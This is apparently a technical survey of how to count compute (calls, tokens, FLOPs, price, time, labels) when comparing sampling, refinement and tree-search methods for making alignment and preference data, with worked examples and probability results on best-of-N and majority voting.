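# Compute accounting in comparisons of search and sampling methods for alignment data

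## How alignment data is made by sampling, reranking, refining and searching

Alignment data is text used to teach a language model how to behave, after a much larger first round of training has taught it to continue text. It can be example responses, pairs of responses with the better one marked, or responses with their steps marked separately. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most popular datasets of pairs are now synthetic, meaning that models write the responses and a strong model picks the better one.

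The simplest way to make alignment data is to draw one response from a model and keep it. Other methods draw many responses and keep the best, have the model criticise and rewrite its own draft, or explore a tree of partial responses. These more elaborate methods often perform better in comparisons, but they also use more computation, sometimes many times more. Compute accounting records how much each method used, so that researchers can compare methods given the same amount of computation.

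### One prompt, two responses

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper on training a harmless assistant with AI feedback, gives an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first agrees and recommends a made-up app. After being told to criticise and rewrite that response, it says that hacking in would invade the neighbour's privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble. Marking the second response as chosen and the first as rejected makes a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which is preferred.

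Supervised fine-tuning uses only the good response in each pair. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of the response (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Bai and colleagues used their rewritten responses this way, so the pairing above only illustrates another way the same texts could have been used.

Training on pairs used to take two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, so that the chosen response in each pair tended to get the higher number. They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO for short, minimises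 this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_c - g_r)\big)\big], \qquad g_i = \log\frac{p(y_i)}{p_0(y_i)}$$

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The model in training gives a response probability p given the prompt, and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, gives it probability p_0. The response's gain, g, is the logarithm of p/p_0 and measures how much more probable the response has become since the start of training. The gain is g_c for the chosen response and g_r for the rejected one. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and E is the average over all pairs. Training widens the gap between the two gains in favor of the chosen response.

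When training starts, the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.5, the product β(g_c − g_r) is also about 0.69, its sigmoid σ is two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41. The pair's weight in the next update falls from a half to a third, because DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between g_c and g_r, not on whether either probability rises. Lambert notes that the probabilities of both responses often fall during training, with the rejected one falling further.

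A verifier decides which response is better. It can be a program, a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a person. The task limits which of these can be used. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) wrote 23 constraints that code can check, such as requiring each sentence to have more words than the last, and scored each response by the share of its constraints that it met. No such program exists for choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert, so the choice has to be made by a person or by a model that imitates people's choices.

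### Drawing whole responses

In rejection sampling, a model called the generator writes N independent responses to each prompt. A verifier scores them all, and the developer fine-tunes on those that pass. According to Lambert, successful implementations typically use 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, often with a sampling temperature (which controls how much responses vary) between 0.7 and 1.0.

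Responses can be selected separately for each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the top response to each prompt retains one that scored only 0.6, because no response to the fifth prompt scored higher. Keeping the five highest scores overall replaces it with one that scored 0.7, a second response to the third prompt. Both rules keep five responses, but the developer uses compute to generate all twenty.

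The same draws can supply preference pairs. The third prompt's responses scored 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, so the first and second would make a high-low pair. Kim and colleagues build their pairs this way. *HS-STaR* (2025), a method for training a model on its own solutions to reasoning problems, separates correct from incorrect responses, ranks each group by reward score, and pairs the top k of one group with the top k of the other, where k is the size of the smaller group. If twelve of sixteen responses are correct, this gives four pairs, but if all sixteen are correct it gives none, though generating them takes just as much compute.

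Best-of-N, or reranking, keeps the single response that the verifier ranks first. Lambert uses the name only for answering a user, with no training afterwards, but the sampling and scoring are the same if the winner becomes a fine-tuning example. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) separates two things on which all such methods depend, which are whether the samples include a good response and whether the selection finds it. Drawing more samples helps with the first but does not fix a poor verifier.

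Self-consistency replaces the verifier with a vote. The generator answers a question N times, and the most common final answer is selected. The method needs answers that a program can extract and compare, as in arithmetic, and it relies on correct solutions agreeing more often than wrong ones do. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used the vote to build preference pairs for training. Suppose that of eight responses to a word problem, five end in 18, two in 20 and one in 24. One of the five, picked at random, becomes the chosen response, and the one ending in 24 becomes the rejected one. For the first round of training on mathematics problems, they required the most common answer to have at least half of the votes. They also weighted each pair's loss by the difference in vote share between the chosen and rejected answers, here (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

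Training made the model more consistent, so fewer of its answers differed from the most common one. To find an answer to reject, Prasad and colleagues sampled eight more responses at a higher temperature, which added compute that is easy to overlook.

### Criticising and rewriting

Refinement works on one response at a time. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) have a single model write a draft, critique it, and rewrite it using the critique. In one of their examples, the draft is a function that adds up the whole numbers to n in a loop. The critique is that the loop is slow and could be replaced by the formula n(n+1)/2, which the rewrite uses. The model keeps critiquing and rewriting until a critique signals that the work is done or the rounds run out. Each rewriting prompt includes all earlier drafts and critiques, so the input gets longer every round.

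Madaan and colleagues used a loop of critique and rewriting to improve answers, without training a model. Bai and colleagues used a similar loop to make training data. They wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each critique and rewrite, and ran four rounds per prompt. They then used the rewritten responses from every round for supervised fine-tuning.

A refinement loop produces one or more chosen responses. The developer can also form a preference pair from the final version and the first draft, assuming the final version is better. Checking that assumption requires a verifier, which the loop does not include.

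Bai and colleagues obtained their preference pairs differently. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to a prompt, and a second model judged which better satisfied a principle. In the terms above, this is sampling with an AI verifier, though the paper is best known for its critiques.

### Searching through partial responses

Tree search evaluates responses while they are still unfinished, whereas all the methods so far evaluate complete ones. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes writing as a sequence of decisions, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action appends another step. A score can come at the end, as an outcome reward, or along the way, as process rewards. A process reward model provides process rewards. Zhang and colleagues liken what it learns to partial credit, and training it usually requires a label for each step,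 from a person or an algorithm.

Beam search is the simplest way to use such a model. With a beam of four, the generator proposes four next steps for each of four partial responses, the process reward model scores the sixteen candidates, and the search continues from the best four. Over ten steps, the generator writes 160 steps, including sixteen openings, and at most forty of them appear in the four finished responses. The developer can keep the best of the four as a chosen response. The developer can also pair a surviving step with a rejected alternative from the same partial response, which gives a pair with an identical beginning.

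Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does not commit itself so early. It keeps the whole tree, returns to branches that it left, and repeats four operations. The first is selection. Starting from the prompt, the search moves down the tree, at each point taking the branch with the highest value of a formula such as this one, which Zhang and colleagues give:

$$\text{UCT}(a) = \frac{w_a}{n_a} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n_a}}$$

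The first term is the average reward of branch a, its total reward w_a divided by its number of visits n_a. The second is a bonus for branches with few visits, scaled by the constant c. If a parent has twelve visits and c is 1, a branch with ten visits and an average reward of 0.7 scores 1.20. A branch with two visits and an average reward of 0.5 scores 1.61, so the search tries it next despite its lower average.

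When selection reaches a leaf of the tree, expansion adds possible next steps there. A rollout then continues one of them to the end of the response so that a verifier can score the complete response. Finally, backup uses the result to update the visit count and average value of every step on the path. After many repetitions, a step's value reflects how well the responses containing it scored.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, adapt this to make data. Their selection formula scales the bonus by the generator's own probability for a step, which steers the search towards likely continuations. They score a finished response 1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, then add the generator's confidence in its own reasoning. At each depth of the finished tree, they pair the sibling steps with the highest and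 lowest values as chosen and rejected, so a tree ten steps deep gives ten pairs from one prompt. They also use visit counts to adjust the training loss, so that it favours neither step in a pair if the search visited both equally often.

Kim and colleagues pair complete rollouts from sibling branches instead of single steps. Either way, the two texts are identical up to the fork. That shared part contributes the same amount to both terms of the DPO loss, so it cancels and leaves only the difference after the fork. Two independent draws rarely share a long opening, so their contrast spreads over the whole response and includes differences unrelated to quality. This advantage is the best argument for tree search as a source of data, as opposed to a source of good answers. That argument leaves out the compute required, and Kim and colleagues describe MCTS as the more resource-intensive of their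 two methods.

### Seven calls against one

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model: a draft, three critiques and three rewrites. A final critique to confirm that the work is done adds an eighth. Madaan and colleagues mainly compared the refined response with a single answer from the same model, which takes one call, and the refined response won on most of their tasks. But a method that uses seven calls ought to beat a method that uses one, so this result alone is not evidence that the critiques helped. The same seven calls could have been used to generate six independent drafts and pick the best.

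Madaan and colleagues recognized this problem and ran a second test, in which human judges preferred the refined response to all of four independent samples. This comparison is much fairer, but it still compares four model calls with as many as nine, because their experiments allowed up to four rounds of refinement.

A good control holds compute fixed and removes one ingredient. Lambert's companion code does this for rejection sampling by training one model on the responses that the reward model ranks highest and another on a random selection from the same pool. Both use the same amount of compute for generation, so a difference between them comes from the selection. Refinement is harder to control this way because removing the critique also removes a call, and calls differ in length, so how to count them depends on the choice of units.

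The evidence on all these methods concerns whether a method finds a better response for the same compute, and whether training on its output produces a better model for the same compute.

Better chosen responses do not guarantee better training data for DPO. DPO learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, so both matter equally, and using search to improve only the chosen one may add little to the contrast. Lambert describes two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. They created the contrast through their choice of generators, without search. The number of prompts matters too, since compute used on a deep search tree for one problem is not available for others.

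The two methods also use compute at different times. Self-consistency at inference draws N samples for every question. Prasad and colleagues do their sampling and voting while making the training data, and the trained model can then answer with a single sample.

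## Units of cost, and one job counted in each of them

Take a prompt of 100 tokens that calls for a response of 400. The generator has 8 billion parameters, and so does the reward model. A developer who wants one good response for a training set could get it in any of these ways:

- Best-of-8: the generator writes eight full responses, and the reward model scores each of them.
- Refinement: the generator writes a draft and then, three times over, a 200-token critique and a 400-token rewrite. Each critique prompt contains the request and the latest version, and each rewriting prompt adds the critique. No reward model takes part.
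- Beam search: at each of four levels, the generator writes eight continuations of 100 tokens and the reward model scores all eight.

The choice of unit determines which of these methods counts as using the least compute, and several common units leave out much of the work. The calculations below exclude the short critique and rewrite instructions.

### Calls and tokens

A model call is one request in which a model reads text and then either writes more or returns a score. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe the number of calls as a rough measure of budget, but one that researchers can usefully work out before running anything. They count each sample as a separate call, even when several samples answer the same prompt.

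Counted this way, best-of-8 makes 8 generator calls, refinement 7 and beam search 32. This makes beam search look as if it uses four times as much compute as best-of-8, but its calls are shorter, and the generator writes the same amount of text in both. According to *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), a count of calls is as good as a count of arithmetic when every call goes to the same model on the same task and reads and writes about the same amount. The paper also leaves out the verifier's work as either negligible or the same for every method. That assumption fails here because the reward model is called 8 times in best-of-8, 32 times in beam search and never in refinement.

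Output tokens are all the tokens that the generator writes, including critiques and discarded drafts. They exclude everything that a model reads. Best-of-8 produces 8 × 400 = 3,200 output tokens, refinement produces 400 + 3 × (200 + 400) = 2,200, and beam search produces 4 × 8 × 100 = 3,200. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) uses this unit because running time depends on the hardware, the batch size and how much work runs in parallel, which are not part of the method.

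The total token count includes both input and output. In best-of-8, the input to each of the eight calls is the 100-token prompt, so the generator processes 800 input tokens and 3,200 output tokens, or 4,000 in total. In refinement, the input is 100 tokens for the first call, 500 for each critique call (the prompt and the current version) and 700 for each rewriting call. The input adds up to 3,700 tokens, and the total is 5,900. In beam search, the input to each call is 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens at successive levels. With eight calls per level, the input adds up to 8,000 tokens, and the total is 11,200.

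Refinement writes the fewest tokens, but its generator handles almost 50% more tokens than the generator in best-of-8. Including the tokens that the reward model reads changes the order again. In best-of-8, the reward model reads eight complete texts of 500 tokens each, or 4,000 tokens. In beam search, it reads eight texts at each of four levels, and the texts are 200 tokens long at the first level, then 300, 400 and 500, for a total of 11,200 tokens. With both models included, the totals are 8,000 tokens for best-of-8, 5,900 for refinement and 22,400 for beam search.

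Input tokens matter in real experiments too. Mirzaei tested a form of best-of-8 in which the generator itself reads its eight solutions and picks one. This method used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for self-consistency, where the only input is the question. Counting input as well as output therefore made best-of-8 look worse against self-consistency. In one setting, its deficit grew from 14.1 to 16.8 percentage points.

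### Arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers of the kind that models compute with. Reading or writing one token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, because each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition. The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, apply it to methods with a separate reward model:

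$$C = \sum_{u} 2P_{\text{gen}}\,(T^{\text{in}}_u + T^{\text{out}}_u) + \sum_{v} 2P_{\text{rm}}\,T^{\text{in}}_v$$

The first sum runs over the generator's calls, where P_gen is its number of parameters and T is the total number of input and output tokens. The second runs over the reward model's calls. A reward model generates no tokens, and computing the score after processing the input takes almost no compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts this step at 2 FLOPs per unit of the model's width, once per response. For a width of 4,096, this is about 8,000 FLOPs, compared with 16 billion for processing a single input token with 8 billion parameters.

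The two models in this example are the same size, so a token takes 16 billion FLOPs in either. In other comparisons, the sizes often differ. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) pairs a generator of 1.5 billion parameters with a process reward model of 7 billion, so scoring a token takes almost five times as much compute as generating one. The paper's token cost counts only the generator's output, but its measure of time includes the scoring.

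A model can store its intermediate results for text it has just processed in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process that text again. On this basis, *AVIS* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, derives an amount of compute proportional to the tokens read plus the tokens written, and lets several samples share one reading of the prompt. The FLOP count depends heavily on how much a program reuses these stored results.

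Suppose first that the generator reuses its text in best-of-8 and beam search, where the calls belong to one batch or one tree. Refinement reuses nothing, as can happen when its calls reach a server as separate requests, and neither does the reward model. The sums are then:

- Best-of-8: the generator handles 100 + 3,200 = 3,300 tokens and the reward model 4,000. Together that is 7,300 tokens, or about 117 trillion FLOPs.
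- Refinement: 3,700 + 2,200 = 5,900 tokens, or about 94 trillion FLOPs.
- Beam search: the generator handles 3,300 tokens and the reward model 11,200. Together that is 14,500 tokens, or about 232 trillion FLOPs.

Now suppose that both models reuse everything they can. The reward model also reads the prompt once and each new piece of text once, so it handles 3,300 tokens in both best-of-8 and beam search. Each method then processes 6,600 tokens in total, which takes about 106 trillion FLOPs. The earlier difference between them came entirely from the reward model rereading the openings of partial responses. Refinement falls to 2,300 tokens, or about 37 trillion FLOPs.

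That last figure assumes that the model processes every token only once, which requires each refinement prompt to keep all the earlier drafts and critiques and add new text at the end. The stored results for a piece of text depend on everything before it, so the model can reuse them only if the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did. If the prompt keeps only the latest version, that version moves to a new position directly after the request, and the model has to process it again in the second and third rounds. The total is then 3,100 tokens, or about 50 trillion FLOPs. Keeping the full history without a cache takes the most compute, at 9,500 tokens and 152 trillion FLOPs, more than best-of-8. If a paper reports FLOPs for a refinement method without describing its prompts and cache, readers can't tell which of these figures applies.

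The rule of 2 FLOPs per parameter omits the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) gives this work as 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens, in FLOPs per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it adds under 2% to the compute per token after 500 tokens, but doubles it after about 30,000. The rule is therefore accurate enough for short chat responses but seriously underestimates the compute for long chains of reasoning.

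Kaplan and colleagues also left out the parameters that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. In Qwen3-1.7B, the small model used in the looped-transformer paper, choosing among 151,936 possible tokens accounts for about 18% of the matrix arithmetic for each token written. For mixture-of-experts models, counting every parameter would instead overstate the compute, so the formula should include only the parameters each token passes through.

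The term "FLOP" is ambiguous. According to *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022), some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, and others count them as two. One paper could therefore report best-of-8 as 117 trillion FLOPs and another as 58 trillion.

### Money, time and labels

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, at one rate for input and another for output. Wang and colleagues write the price as a × input + b × output, and note that a customer who draws several samples from one prompt may pay for the input only once. If the customer instead pays for input on every call and b is five times a, the generator costs 16,800 for best-of-8, 14,700 for refinement and 24,000 for beam search, in units of a. If b is only twice a, best-of-8 costs 7,200 and refinement 8,100, so a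 change in rates can reverse which of the two is cheaper. Charging for the reward model's input at rate a raises the totals at b = 5a to 20,800 for best-of-8 and 35,200 for beam search. Prices also include the seller's margin and discounts, which have nothing to do with the method.

Wall-clock time is the time from start to finish on stated hardware. A model writes each response one token at a time but can write several responses in parallel, so the number of tokens it must generate in sequence gives a rough estimate of the wait. That number is 400 for best-of-8, 400 for beam search and 2,200 for refinement, in which each text depends on the one before. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in practice, best-of-N has to wait for its longest response. Beam search has to stop at every level until the reward model has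 scored all the branches, so it waits for scores four times, while best-of-8 waits once. The figure of 400 does not include these waits. Huang and colleagues give the pauses in beam search as their main reason for not treating all tokens as equal.

GPU-hours are the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most language models) a job occupies, multiplied by the hours it occupies them. Eight GPUs occupied for half an hour make four GPU-hours, whether or not they were busy. The unit means little without the type of chip, since a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one.

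Utilisation connects FLOPs to GPU time. *The Framework Tax* (2023) defines it as the operations per second that a program achieves divided by the chip's peak rate. On a chip with a peak of 300 trillion FLOPs per second, the 117 trillion FLOPs of best-of-8 would take 0.4 seconds at full utilisation and 4 seconds at 10% utilisation. The chip loses time fetching parameters and cached text from memory, and a FLOP count doesn't include that time. The cache also takes up memory, and Zhang and colleagues list its size as a separate cost.

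Changing the unit can reverse a ranking. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared neural network designs by parameters, FLOPs and speed. A design that used the same parameters in every layer looked efficient by parameter count but inefficient by FLOPs, while a mixture-of-experts design looked efficient by FLOPs but inefficient by parameter count. They concluded that no single measure is enough, and warned that researchers can mislead, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only the measure that suits their method.

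When the verifier is a person, labels are likely to cost more than computation. A label is one judgement, such as a score or a choice between two responses. Best-of-8 would need eight scores, while beam search would need 32, most of them for unfinished text, and would have to pause until the person gave them. A trained reward model removes that wait, but somebody already paid for the labels used to train it.

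### The three methods side by side

| Unit | Best-of-8 | Refinement | Beam search | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator calls | 8 | 7 | 32 | Refinement |
| Output tokens | 3,200 | 2,200 | 3,200 | Refinement |
| Total tokens, generator only, no reuse | 4,000 | 5,900 | 11,200 | Best-of-8 |
| Total tokens, both models, no reuse | 8,000 | 5,900 | 22,400 | Refinement |
| FLOPs (trillions), generator reuse in best-of-8 and beam search only | 117 | 94 | 232 | Refinement |
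| FLOPs (trillions), full reuse | 106 | 37 | 106 | Refinement |
| Price of both models, with b = 5a (in units of a) | 20,800 | 14,700 | 35,200 | Refinement |
| Tokens that must follow one another | 400 | 2,200 | 400 | Best-of-8 and beam search |
| Reward-model calls or labels | 8 | 0 | 32 | Refinement |

GPU-hours are missing because they depend on utilisation, which nobody can work out from token counts alone.

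Refinement has the lowest count in most rows, partly because it has no verifier, but it must write by far the most tokens in sequence. Comparing best-of-8 with beam search comes closer to testing whether search is worth the compute, and the result depends almost entirely on the unit. Beam search uses as many output tokens as best-of-8, twice as many FLOPs if the reward model rereads, and four times as many calls.

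### Making the costs equal

A comparison is compute-matched if the methods cost the same in a named unit. Researchers have several ways to arrange this.

One approach is to give every method the same limit. Wang and colleagues allowed each question at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens. Self-consistency drew 20 samples. A debate among six copies of a model over three rounds made 18 calls. Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, could make ten attempts with nine reflections between them. However, methods with the same limit can use different amounts of compute. A method that can stop early may use a fraction of what it was allowed, and methods that work in large steps may fit the limit badly. Under a limit of 20 calls, for example, the beam search above would stop after its second level with half a response.

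*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives each method 8,192 tokens in total, so eight samples get 1,024 tokens each, and so do eight beams. A method with many samples may then fail because its responses reach their token limit. *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts the number of candidates rather than the length of responses. It matches three setups at similar numbers of FLOPs: best-of-16 with refinement, a tree search with best-of-8, and a combined method with best-of-4.

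Mirzaei starts from realised cost, which is what a method spent when it ran. Self-consistency works with any number of samples, so its accuracy forms a curve that rises with cost. Mirzaei finds the point on this curve where self-consistency costs as much as the method under test, interpolating between whole numbers of samples, and compares the accuracies there. This is the fairest of the procedures, since no method gets credit for money it did not spend or blame for money it did not use. It still requires a unit. The same idea applied to the example, with best-of-N as the baseline, gives these opponents:

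| Cost held equal | Best-of-N to set against refinement | Best-of-N to set against beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Generator calls | N = 7 | N = 32 |
| Output tokens | N = 5.5 | N = 8 |
| FLOPs, generator reuse in best-of-N and beam search only | N = 6.4 | N = 16 |
| FLOPs, full reuse | N = 2.6 | N = 8 |

For the third row, best-of-N processes 100 + 900N tokens, counting the prompt once and, for each response, 400 tokens to write it and 500 to score it. Setting that equal to the 14,500 tokens of beam search gives N = 16. If a beam search beats best-of-8 but loses to best-of-16, one paper could therefore report it as a success and another as a failure, with both claiming equal compute. The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Self-consistency needs no reward model, so 14.5 samples of it would use the same 5,900 tokens as refinement without reuse.

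Bilal and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the extra FLOPs, and say that this is not a comparison at equal budgets. The ratio can't replace such a comparison. Accuracy usually rises steeply with the first few samples and then flattens, so a high ratio may only mean that a method stopped early.

Researchers who train on the results often keep the datasets the same size. They might train one model on 10,000 pairs from best-of-N and another on 10,000 pairs from tree search. This controls for the amount of training data and, roughly, for training compute, but not for the compute used to make the pairs. In the example, best-of-8 yields one pair for 117 trillion FLOPs if the developer keeps only the best and worst responses. Beam search yields four pairs for 232 trillion, or 58 trillion each, if the developer takes one from every level. But the developer could also sort the eight independent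 responses into four pairs, at 29 trillion each. Datasets with the same number of pairs can also require different numbers of prompts. To make 10,000 pairs, the first scheme needs 10,000 prompts and each of the others needs 2,500.

Wall-clock time is a suitable unit for methods that run while someone waits. Manvi and colleagues frame the problem as getting the best result from a fixed amount of it. Refinement does badly by this standard. In the time it takes to write its 2,200 tokens in sequence, a machine that can write eight responses at once could finish five batches, or forty responses, ignoring scoring time and any slowdown from running eight together. This matters little to someone making a dataset overnight, because the machine can refine responses to many prompts at the same time.

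### Three attempts each

The simplest way to match methods is to give each the same number of candidates. Bilal and colleagues do this in their main comparison, where self-consistency draws eight samples and their own method starts from eight and refines each one four times. Each refinement takes three calls, so their method makes 104 calls while self-consistency makes 8. They acknowledge that the comparison fixes the number of samples and not the FLOPs.

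*Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (Yu, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example because it reports token counts beside the results. The task is to turn a written description of an optimisation problem, such as minimising the power two radios use, into a program that solves it. The method uses MCTS to search over plans for writing the program, and a second model scores the result of running each program.

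To check whether the method wins only because it considers more candidates, the experiment gave it three attempts at each of 100 problems and gave ordinary prompting three independent attempts. A problem counted as solved if any of the three attempts matched the reference solution.

| Method | Solved in three attempts | Average share of single attempts correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
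| Ordinary prompting | 78% | 75.0% | 13,788 |
| Full tree search | 82% | 66.3% | 64,584 |
| Search on a few problems, reuse of the best plan on the rest | 78% | 74.0% | 19,595 |

Yu and colleagues state that this equalises opportunities, not total compute. The full search solved four more problems in a hundred than ordinary prompting, a difference small enough to be chance, and used 4.7 times as many tokens. The lighter variant used 42% more tokens than ordinary prompting and solved the same number of problems.

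The tree search's individual attempts were worse on average, but it more often had at least one correct program among the three, so it seems to have produced more varied programs. Variety is useful when there is a reliable way to pick the right program, which the reference solution provided here.

The full search's token budget would have covered 14 ordinary attempts at about 4,600 tokens each. Those attempts might not have closed the gap. Going from one attempt to three raised ordinary prompting only from 75% to 78%, which suggests that it tends to fail on the same problems. Yu and colleagues did not test ordinary prompting with 14 attempts, which would settle the question.

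## What probability theory predicts about spending a fixed budget

Extra attempts at a problem help only if the model has some chance of solving it. If each independent response is correct with probability p, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of getting at least one correct response, which researchers call coverage, is therefore

$$C_N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

When p is 0.2, coverage is 20% with one response, 59% with four, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. The second eight responses use as much compute as the first eight but add only 14 percentage points. A developer who keeps every correct response still gets Np per prompt on average, so the yield per token does not fall. However, a growing share of those responses answer prompts that the dataset already covers.

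The formula applies to one prompt, and using an average p in it overestimates coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from the MATH benchmark of competition problems, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time. With that average, the formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but using each problem's own success rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), Bay and Yearick prove that using the average always overestimates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. They also show that, for a common model of how difficulty varies, the share of unsolved problems shrinks like N^−α, where α is small if many problems are very hard. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times the whole budget, or four times when α is 0.5. Someone making a dataset can avoid much of this extra sampling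 by moving on to a new prompt, since a prompt that the model has failed ten times is probably nearly impossible for it.

### The best of N scores

Helpfulness and style come in degrees, so the natural question there is how good the best response is. Suppose the scores of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. The best of N then lies, on average, this many standard deviations above the mean:

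$$E_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a score falls below x. Any of the N responses could be the best, hence the factor N, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The integral has no simple solution for general N, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates its values:

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
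|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.34 |

Going from 8 responses to 16 doubles the cost and adds 0.34 standard deviations. Growth stays below √(2 ln N), which rises very slowly.

According to the table, the beam search in the earlier worked example would have to find responses 1.42 standard deviations above the mean to beat best-of-N on an equal budget measured in output tokens. The figure is 1.77 for FLOPs (with only the generator reusing its text) and 2.07 for calls. The normal curve is symmetric, so the worst response is expected to lie as far below the mean as the best lies above it, and a preference pair made of the best and worst of eight responses has an expected gap of 2.85 standard deviations.

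Real scores are only roughly normal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the scores of 8,192 responses per prompt with the normal curve and finds systematic departures, particularly in the tails, where best-of-N selects responses when N is large.

The calculation also assumes that the scorer measures quality perfectly. If score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected gain in true quality is only ρE_N. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) uses this relationship to explain why some reward models gain little from more samples. With ρ at 0.5, best-of-8 gains 0.71 standard deviations instead of 1.42, and matching the perfect scorer would take about 270 responses. These figures may be optimistic, since the paper argues that the correlation is usually weaker among the highest-scoring responses.

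### Majority votes

Self-consistency needs no scorer, but it depends on which answer the model gives most often. Take a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability p. For an odd number of votes, the majority is right with probability

$$V_N = \sum_{k>N/2}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

With p at 0.6, the majority of nine votes is right 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes about 98% of the time. With p at 0.4, the same budgets give 27% and 2%. Wang and colleagues used this model to explain why accuracy over a whole benchmark levels off below 100%. As votes are added, the majority answer to each problem settles as right or wrong, quickly if p is far from 0.5 and slowly if it is near. If half the problems in a benchmark had p at 0.6 and half had p at 0.4, accuracy would be 50% with any number of votes.

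When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Bay and Yearick prove that the vote converges to the model's most common answer, right or wrong. They sampled 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from a one-billion-parameter model. At least one answer was correct on 88% of problems, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of problems. On the other problems that voting got right, the wrong answers were varied enough that the correct one still received the most votes.

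The number of votes needed depends on Δ, the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while best-of-N with a reliable scorer needs about 1/Δ. For a lead of ten percentage points, that is roughly 100 samples for voting and 10 for best-of-N. If the lead is negative, more votes make the result worse. This happens often on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond's science questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

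Using votes as training labels carries the same risk. Prasad and colleagues use a vote threshold and weights to guard against unstable labels, but this method keeps the questions on which the model is consistently wrong and gives them large weights.

### Why a flawed verifier caps the gain

A verifier that rejects a correct response wastes compute, and the developer can make up for it by drawing again. Accepting a wrong response does more lasting damage. Let τ be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the developer picks at random among the accepted responses, Iyengar proves that the pick is correct with probability

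$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

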